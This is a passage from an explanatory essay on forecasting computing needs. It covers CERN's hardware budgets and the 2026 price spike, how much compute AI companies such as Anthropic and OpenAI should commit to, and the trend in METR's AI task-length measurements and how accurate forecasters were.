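The experiments responded mainly by reducing the computing they needed. By 2020 they had cut their estimates of that need by as much as a factor of ten from the first ones, made a few years earlier. That is about four times the effect of lowering the assumed yearly gain from 20% to 10%. Part of the saving came from better software for event reconstruction, which uses the detector's signals to identify the particles a collision produced. With the old software, reconstruction time would have grown exponentially as more collisions overlapped.

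Simulation offered further savings. Physicists compare real collisions with simulated ones, and Geant4, a program that simulates how particles pass through a detector, used around half of the network's computing. A faster Geant4 would help every experiment. The planners also wanted to use rougher, faster simulations where the physics allowed, and to adapt the software to graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many similar calculations at once.

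To save storage, the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, created very small data formats that contain only what most analyses need. Computing centres can keep temporary copies of these near their processors instead of repeatedly fetching the full data. The network had also been sending out advance copies that physicists rarely or never opened. Under the new plan, a smaller number of large centres store the data and send it out on request.

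These changes are useful at any rate of progress, so the experiments could start on them without settling the forecast first. They also stopped relying on a single projection. In 2022 ATLAS and CMS published two scenarios for their needs, about a factor of two apart, depending on how much of the software work succeeded. They compare such scenarios with two projections of the computing capacity a flat budget will buy, one growing by 10% a year and the other by 20%. Panzer-Steindel thought the overall uncertainty was at least a factor of two.

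Delays to the collider also helped. Bird was planning for 2025, but by 2024 the first full year of running had slipped to 2029. If the computing a fixed budget can buy grows by 10% a year, those four extra years let the same yearly budget buy 46% more. The previous chapters described waiting on a smaller scale, though nobody delayed the collider to get cheaper computers.

### When hardware prices doubled

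Both of CERN's curves go up every year. But in late 2025 and early 2026, prices rose sharply instead of falling, because AI companies were buying up memory and fast storage for their data centres. Memory became about five times as expensive in six months, according to Atzori and colleagues. The Flatiron Institute in New York, where Fisk works, ordered equipment for $6.5 million in September 2025. The manufacturers cancelled its autumn orders because they would have lost too much money on them. In February 2026 the same equipment would have cost $13 million, and three weeks later $19 million.

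| | Earlier price | Price in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Server for general scientific computing | $32,000 | $95,000 |
| Server with eight GPUs | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 200 petabytes of solid-state storage | $55 million | $96 million |

The price of ordinary hard disks rose by only about 10%, and their capacity rose slightly more. Scientific servers were among the worst affected, partly because physicists had adapted to multi-core chips in a way that had been cheap for years but used a lot of memory. Their programs need about 3 gigabytes of memory for each core, so a processor with 256 cores needs 768 gigabytes.

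Atzori and colleagues estimate that the computers physicists depend on doubled in price within six months. They point out that if price-performance improves by 20% a year from then on, the budget will buy no more than was projected at the old rate of 10%. The arithmetic supports this for a plan about eight years long, since eight years of improvement at 10% instead of 20% also halves what the budget can buy by the end.

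A doubling of price is a backward jump of 3.8 years if the usual gain is 20% a year, and of 7.3 years if it is 10%. The general-purpose server tripled in price, a setback of more than eleven years at 10%. CERN's planners had expected this kind of trouble but could not quantify it. In 2020 WLCG warned that prices could change greatly within months, and in 2024 Panzer-Steindel wrote that costs might "go in the wrong direction". The jump came from demand, not from a breakthrough in storage technology, which he had considered very unlikely because a newcomer would need billions of dollars to challenge a few established firms.

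The price rises changed which computers were worth buying. A GPU server used to cost about ten times as much as an ordinary one, so rewriting a program for GPUs made sense for physicists only if it would then run ten to twenty times faster. Now the GPU server costs about four times as much, and a speedup of three to five times is enough to justify the rewrite. GPUs have also been improving by about 25% a year, compared with 15% for ordinary processors, so rewriting should become more worthwhile over time.

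Old machines also became more valuable. When computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a five-year-old machine was only 10% as fast as a new one. Atzori and colleagues now suggest keeping ordinary servers for eight to ten years instead of five or six. With a flat budget and steady progress, keeping each machine for ten years instead of five raises total capacity by 40% if price-performance improves by 20% a year, and by 62% if it improves by 10%. These figures leave out electricity and breakdowns, which are the main reasons to replace machines sooner. The gain is larger when progress is slower, which is when planners most need the extra capacity.

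Nobody knows whether the high prices will last. Atzori and colleagues describe three possibilities: AI companies fail and sell capacity cheaply, investment accelerates and prices rise further, or new factories open and prices settle at the present level. American suppliers were holding their quotes for only two weeks, so even a one-month forecast was of limited use.

### A wrong rate and a sudden change

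Pixar's plan could tolerate a larger error in the expected rate of improvement than CERN's because computers were improving so quickly. If the yearly gain had been 48% instead of 58%, Pixar would have waited about ten months longer for its tenfold improvement. For a planner who expects 20% and gets 10%, the same error of ten percentage points lengthens the wait for a tenfold improvement from 12.6 years to 24.

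The shape of progress, smooth or in jumps, may matter as much as its rate, depending on how the planner buys. Suppose a laboratory has the same budget every year and needs as much computing as possible in year 10. Machines last five years, so only those bought in years 6 to 10 count. One unit of computing is what a year's budget buys today. The laboratory can either buy machines every year or save the money from years 6 to 10 and spend it all at the end.

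| Progress over ten years | Buys every year | Saves and buys in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 20% a year | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| Smooth, 15% a year | 15.6 | 20.2 |
| Smooth, 10% a year | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Same total gain as 15%, in one step in year 6 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Same total gain as 15%, in one step in year 10 | 8.0 | 20.2 |
| Smooth, 15% a year, but prices double in year 10 | 13.6 | 10.1 |

For the laboratory that buys every year, the date of a single large step changes the result by a factor of 2.5. Steady improvement of 10% a year instead of 20% changes it by a factor of two. A planner who worries only about jumps could therefore miss a danger that is nearly as large and harder to notice, because one year at 10% instead of 20% leaves the budget only about 8% short.

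The laboratory that saves its money gets the same amount of computing whenever the step comes, as long as it comes before the purchase. The rate of progress still matters to it just as much. If prices double in the year it buys, it gets half as much computing, while the laboratory that bought every year loses only 13%.

In 2024 Panzer-Steindel proposed something close to the second plan for CERN's computing centre. The centre would make no major purchases for several years, keep its equipment for at least seven, and save towards an investment of about 50 million Swiss francs for the upgraded collider. The main purchases of processors would start in 2028. If prices have fallen back by then, CERN will have been lucky to buy little hardware in 2026. If they are still twice as high, spreading the purchases over several years would at least keep it from spending all its savings at a single price.

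## How much computing power an AI company should order

CERN's planners know roughly how much money they will have and must guess how much computing it will buy. An AI company can fix the cost of its computing years ahead by contract, but it doesn't know how much revenue it will have when the bills arrive. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, why he wasn't buying far more compute if he expected AI to match "a country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei explained why Anthropic could not simply order enough to keep up with its own growth trend.

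### An order sized to the trend

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Building or reserving a data centre takes one or two years, so in early 2026 Amodei had to decide how much compute the company would have at the end of 2027. The table starts from annualised revenue of $10 billion, which is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year.

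| Growth | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Ninefold a year | $90 billion | $810 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion |

Amodei imagined ordering $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue growing ninefold a year instead of tenfold would be enough to cause this shortfall. A five-week delay would be too, because revenue growing tenfold a year takes only that long to rise from $800 billion to $1 trillion.

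Nobody could have filled such an order. Amodei estimated that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity in 2026 and 30 to 40 GW in 2027, and that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Even at the top of those ranges, two years of building would supply all AI companies together with only $825 billion of compute a year. But the same problem arises with smaller orders. Amodei chose to prepare for revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away if growth continued at the old rate.

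### The standard ordering rule

Shops face a similar choice with goods that they must order before they know how many they will sell. The textbook example is a newspaper seller, who loses a sale by ordering too few papers and is left with worthless ones by ordering too many. The best order satisfies

chance that demand is no higher than the order = S / (S + E)

where S is the loss for each unit the seller is short and E is the loss for each unit left over.

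To see why, suppose the seller considers adding one more unit to the order. If F is the chance that demand will be no higher than the present order, the extra unit goes to waste with probability F and prevents a lost sale with probability 1 − F. The unit is worth adding as long as (1 − F) × S exceeds F × E. The two sides are equal when F = S / (S + E).

If an AI company loses $2 for every dollar of compute it is short and $1 for every dollar of compute it doesn't need, the rule gives 2/3. The company should order enough to have a 67% chance of meeting all demand, which is the 67th percentile of demand. This is more than the median forecast because shortages cost more than leftovers.

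The size of the order depends heavily on these two costs. A shortage can do lasting harm if customers move to a competitor and stay there. It also leaves less compute for training new models, which longer training runs can't fully make up for. But compute that customers don't need is still useful for research. If research recovers half the cost of that compute, E falls to 50 cents and the company should order for the 80th percentile.

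Patel pressed this second point, arguing that a company with a country of geniuses could always put them to work on better AI. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. In his simplified model, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on research and half on serving customers. Moving another $20 billion to research would give it only 1.4 times as much research compute, which he thought would improve its AI only slightly. He conceded that a competitor's much larger order would make some difference, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

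### Why the risk of bankruptcy lowers the order

The ordering rule treats a loss of $400 billion as exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of $4 billion. This makes sense for a newspaper seller, who stays in business after a bad day and whose good and bad days average out. But a company that goes bankrupt also loses all its future profits.

Suppose Anthropic's revenue were equally likely to grow by a factor of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10 a year. After two years it would be $40 billion, $90 billion, $250 billion, $490 billion or $1,000 billion. Suppose also that each dollar of revenue needs a dollar of compute, that each dollar of shortage costs $2 and each dollar of leftover compute costs $1, as before, and that the company has $100 billion in reserve to help pay the first year's bill.

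| Compute ordered for the year | Average loss | Chance of being unable to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $140 billion | $558 billion | 0% |
| $250 billion | $470 billion | 40% |
| $490 billion | $422 billion | 60% |
| $1,000 billion | $626 billion | 80% |

The ordering rule gives $490 billion, which has the lowest average loss but would bankrupt the company in three of the five cases. The largest order that is safe in all five is $140 billion, the lowest possible revenue plus the reserve. Ordering $140 billion instead costs $136 billion more on average, almost all of it in lost sales, but avoids a 60% chance of bankruptcy. It is the better choice if the company's future is worth more than about $227 billion. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, it was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to media reports cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic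 says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

Amodei had described a similar policy in December 2025. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that Anthropic wanted to buy only as much compute as it could pay for even in a 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than nine out of ten outcomes. Under this policy, a company can order more compute than such a scenario would require, as long as it could still pay. In the example, the company can order $100 billion more than its lowest possible revenue because it has a reserve. Amodei said his margin for error depended mostly on Anthropic's profit margins, since a company that earns several dollars for each dollar of compute can lose many of its expected sales and still pay.

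But other people may bear part of the loss, which gives the company a reason to order more. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and suppliers sometimes promise to cover a customer's debts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company set up to buy $34.5 billion of chips with borrowed money and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover up to about $29 billion of the lenders' losses. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the debt it doesn't. Such support lets an AI company order more than lenders would otherwise finance, but doesn't change the total loss from a bad forecast.

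### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

In December 2025 Amodei didn't know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year. It was higher than either. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public, and in November it added third-quarter results. The last column of the table shows what revenue would have been in the middle of each quarter if it had grown tenfold from $10 billion over the year.

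| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Annualised | Tenfold trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | $19 billion | $13 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $46 billion | $24 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $68 billion | $42 billion |

Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Instead, revenue rose well above the tenfold trend, and Anthropic had to find more compute at short notice. Short-term commitments made up $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter. This compute cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Compute rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic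 went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, though its costs included $2 billion in non-cash costs from matching employees' donations.

If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, the third-quarter bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower, which is a rough estimate of what the shortage cost. That would be consistent with short-term compute costing about 50% more than long-term compute. But price cuts also raised compute's share of revenue, while efficiency gains lowered it, so the true premium could be quite different.

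If a company can always make up a shortage by paying 50% more, being a dollar short costs it only 50 cents. Each dollar of unneeded compute still loses it $1, so the ordering rule gives 0.5/1.5, or the 33rd percentile instead of the 67th. By this reasoning, Anthropic's cautious ordering was sensible even though the company turned out to need more. But the argument fails if no compute is for sale at short notice, which is most likely when every AI company is growing faster than expected. It also leaves out customers who hit usage limits and went elsewhere.

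Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a rate of about 4.6-fold a year, which is close to the fivefold rate in Amodei's warning. If that rate continued, annualised revenue would reach about $560 billion at the end of 2027. To reach $1 trillion by then, it would have to grow about sevenfold a year from its third-quarter level. An order sized to the old trend would therefore probably still be far too large, despite the extraordinary first half of 2026.

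### Commitments of $900 billion

By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) breaks down when the payments fall due. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. From October 2027 to the end of 2030 the average is about $117 billion a year. The total sounds close to the trillion-dollar order that Amodei rejected, but his example was for $1 trillion every year. (A further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments lies outside the stated total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).)

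Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, although it pays only as they deliver it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its customers have committed to much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

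Anthropic does have large reserves. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in $288 billion by the end of 2030 and pay $452 billion on its existing commitments. Its other cash costs, if they stayed at about $4.5 billion a quarter, would add $77 billion. The shortfall would be about $240 billion, slightly more than the reserves, so the money would last until around the end of 2030.

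If revenue halved immediately and did not recover, the money would last until about the middle of 2029. Both estimates assume that the company buys no other compute and can use its whole credit line. They suggest that Anthropic had kept fairly close to its 10th-percentile policy, largely because investors had given it so much money. Without those reserves, its revenue would have to grow within the next year to cover its bills.

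The policy would be harder to keep if revenue fell gradually while costs kept rising. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that slower growth in the third quarter could mean demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. In that case, the company could struggle to meet its commitments.

### OpenAI's larger bet

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took a different view of the risks. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. It expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion, so its commitments were about 70 times that. Anthropic's $900.9 billion is about 13 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough because Altman gave only a total and Anthropic's commitments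 run much longer.

Altman argued that having too little compute was both more likely and more dangerous for OpenAI than having too much. Large projects take years to build, so the company had to begin before it had the revenue to pay for them, and he expected that revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. In the ordering rule's terms, he thought that S was large compared with E and that demand would probably be high, both of which favour a large order.

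Amodei said in February that some competitors seemed not to have worked out the risks they were taking. He thought Anthropic could plan more safely because it sells mainly to businesses, which he considered less fickle than consumers and more profitable to serve. But he was judging his competitors from outside, and Anthropic's business customers can still leave.

OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch AI. To meet Altman's expectation, it would have to reach at least $200 billion by the end of 2030, which means growing by a little over 50% a year. Anthropic grew almost that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But OpenAI would have to keep paying for compute in the meantime, and a long pause in growth would make that harder.

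Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to both Altman's warning about shortages and Amodei's warning about relying on the trend. The company needed expensive short-term compute, and its growth slowed in the third quarter.

### Compute, ability and revenue

How much compute an AI company should order depends on three trends that people often treat as one: the amount of compute the industry can supply, the capability of the models, and the amount customers will pay for them.

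The supply of compute is the easiest of the three to predict. Data centres take so long to build that most of next year's capacity is already under construction, and Amodei expected the amount built each year to keep roughly tripling. His estimate of about 300 GW for 2029 was mental arithmetic and could easily be wrong. But the supply can't increase tenfold in a month, because the buildings, power connections and chips would not exist.

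Amodei thought the ability of AI models had also improved roughly as he expected, to within "a year or two". That is good accuracy for a long-range technology forecast, but far too imprecise for ordering compute. If revenue grows tenfold a year, a one-year delay leaves the company with a tenth of the revenue it expected, and a two-year delay leaves it with a hundredth. So even if ability improves smoothly, the order is not safe unless the company knows the speed of progress very precisely.

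An AI company's revenue grows later than its models' ability, and also depends on how quickly businesses adopt the technology. Amodei described revenue growth as a second fast exponential that follows the one in ability. Even a company eager to use an AI programming tool must get approval from its lawyers and security staff, then change how its employees work. If AI could invent cures for every disease in 2027, developing, testing and manufacturing them would still take years. A sudden jump in ability might therefore raise revenue gradually, which would give an AI company more time to order compute than the jump suggests.

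Revenue was the least regular of the three trends in 2026, and it had the most effect on whether Anthropic had ordered the right amount of computing power. Tenfold annual growth is 78% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twice as fast as that in the second quarter and much more slowly in the third, although AI models in general kept improving between June and September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that users disliked some of Anthropic's recent models, while OpenAI's were impressive. If that is right, one company's sales could jump or stall whenever a competitor released a better product, even if the industry as a whole progressed smoothly.

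### Short leases and cancellation rights

A company that can't forecast its revenue can try to delay committing to compute. Anthropic has done this partly by splitting its orders. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it secures space in data centres early but waits to order many of the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain" (company filing, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The buildings take the longest to arrange, but the chips cost more. In the deals that Epoch AI examined, lenders provided about $11 billion for each gigawatt of buildings and up to $35 billion for each gigawatt of chips. If those amounts are typical, reserving only the building commits the company to about a quarter of the full cost.

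Anthropic also has contracts that it can end early. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company agreed to deals with SpaceX between May and October 2026 worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. At full delivery, they cost about $3.1 billion a month. Once initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice. It could then lose at most about $9 billion by ordering too much from SpaceX, rather than the full value of the contracts.

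SpaceX has the same right to leave, as PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) points out, and it develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic can save money by giving notice if demand for AI falls, but if demand jumps, SpaceX might want the chips for itself or for a customer who will pay more. The contract therefore protects Anthropic much better against a fall in demand than against a jump.

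Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed by early November, $213.8 billion, or about 24%, depended on conditions or came with a right to cancel. Only $4.3 billion of that was due in the first twelve months, so it can't include much of the SpaceX bill. Some of the conditions depend on suppliers. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Ending the commitment would spare Anthropic a large bill if lenders lost confidence in AI because demand was falling, but if they became cautious while demand was still rising, Anthropic would lose capacity it needed.

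The right to cancel a lease is worth most when demand may jump on an unknown date. Imagine a company that uses $50 billion of compute a year and must now sign a five-year lease that starts in two years. If its needs will grow smoothly to $200 billion a year by then, it should lease that much. Suppose instead that its needs will stay at $50 billion and then quadruple at some point in the next four years, with every date equally likely. On average the jump comes after two years, but there is a 50% chance that it won't have happened when the lease begins.

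When shortages cost twice as much as leftovers, the ordering rule sets the order at the 67th percentile of demand, which is $200 billion whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. Jumps change the decision only because the company might run out of money while it waits for one. If it has $75 billion in reserve and must pay $150 billion a year for compute it doesn't yet need, it can last six months, and there is a three in eight chance that the jump will take longer. If it could cancel the extra $150 billion a year with 90 days' notice, it would lose about $37 billion and survive.

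Flexible compute usually costs more, so it isn't always the better choice. Suppose a company will either need some extra capacity for five years or never need it at all. A fixed five-year lease costs the same in both cases, while a flexible contract ends after three months if the need doesn't appear. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the flexible contract is cheaper on average as long as its price is less than about 90% higher. If there is a 90% chance that the company will need the capacity, that limit falls to about 10%. This favours long leases for compute that the company is almost sure to use and short ones for demand that may never come, even if the short leases look expensive when demand is high.

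## Extending the trend in AI task length

Amodei based his orders for compute partly on how fast he expected AI models to keep improving. The best-known chart of that improvement comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The chart tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, so forecasters can extend the trend as they do for the price of solar panels.

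### From human working times to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR collects tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security that a computer can mark. It then pays experienced professionals to do them and records how long each task takes them. If several people succeed at a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two. It uses estimates for tasks it has not timed reliably.

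AI agents (models with tools that let them act on a computer) then attempt each task six times. METR checks the results for cheating and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A simple way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

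Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the first six years much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, the curve that had suited the Royal Navy's ships so well.

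A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows the code.

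The table shows how far the horizon has risen. METR published the first four estimates in January 2026, before it corrected an error in its curve fitting that March.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
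| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen because METR ran short of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*), and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Progress on some abilities was still exponential, but the models did worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable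 Tasks*, 2026).

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. She started from Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, and had to choose a growth rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend line begins. The last column shows the horizon each one implies thirteen months after Opus 4.5's release.

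| Line begins in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | about 20 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | about 41 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 110 hours |

Cotra set her median only slightly above the long-run line because recent progress might have been faster, but nobody could yet be sure. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. This was half her median, but ten months of the year remained. The model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

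By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours, close to the result of extending the trend since 2024. Even at the old rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 35 hours by the end of the year, and at the rate since 2023 it would grow to about 60.

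Her range was also too narrow. Its upper end was about where the trend since 2023 would lead if it continued, which was hardly an extreme outcome. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for solar prices, uncertainty about the average rate of change greatly widens the forecast range when the record is short, and the fast period of AI progress was only one or two years old.

### Todd's scores for other forecasters

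Most other forecasters were too cautious as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions from several groups with what happened in the 18 months up to October. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

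| Forecast | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters on a panel | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion of annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
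| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | The median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024 | AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026 |

Todd's own benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster's errors were even larger. One of the most accurate forecasts was AI 2027, a scenario that many readers had thought extreme. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

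The record is somewhat selective. Todd chose the measures and assessed his own work, and several of the measures come from mathematics and programming, where AI improved fastest. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or economic output. Todd may also have been too optimistic about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

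### Jumps, a steeper slope or noise

Most of the misses occurred because growth was faster than Todd assumed. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth of the previous year would last, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old and new rates. There was little evidence for the new rate at the time. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first estimate of the speed-up used only six data points.

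Later data supported the faster rate. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. It also found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. The acceleration came at about the time companies began training models to reason at length and rewarding them for correct answers. In another analysis, Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. A planner who needs AI for other work has less reason to count on the faster rate.

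People who expected a jump did not forecast 2025 well either. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons could reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR estimated its horizon at 2.3 hours at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

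The apparent jump with Opus 4.6 may not be a departure from the trend. Its measured horizon of 12 hours was more than double that of Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier, but with a doubling time of 131 days, the trend already implied about eight hours. The measurement is therefore only about two and a half months ahead of the trend, and because its interval starts at 5.3 hours, it doesn't establish that the model was ahead at all.

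Individual estimates are very noisy. When METR changed about a third of its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131. In a March analysis, METR (2026) named the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty. Joel Becker, who works on the measurements, told Coast FM (*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*) that the staff were "increasingly nervous" about them.

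Errors in the human times matter less for the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as the testers differ from one another, all the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Such an error moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would make a forecast of when AI can do a particular task wrong by about five months. (The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.)

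The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years probably came from the unevenness of the scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because the horizon kept doubling about every 113 days between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5, and both models were already past this range.

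Progress in mathematics is harder to explain as a steeper trend. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Before 2026, forecasters had no series of solved famous problems to extend, so they had to guess how benchmark scores would translate into discoveries, and most guessed badly.

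### The gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Even a correct trend line can mislead an employer whose work differs from METR's tasks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), using figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. He compared the companies' 80% horizons with those he would expect from benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

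Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives an 80% horizon on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The larger ratios exaggerate the gap, because they compare the companies' models with a stronger one. The 26.7 hours is also an estimate, which Naam obtained by converting ECI scores into METR's units. In October Todd thought the 80% horizon was on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year. Even that would be 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

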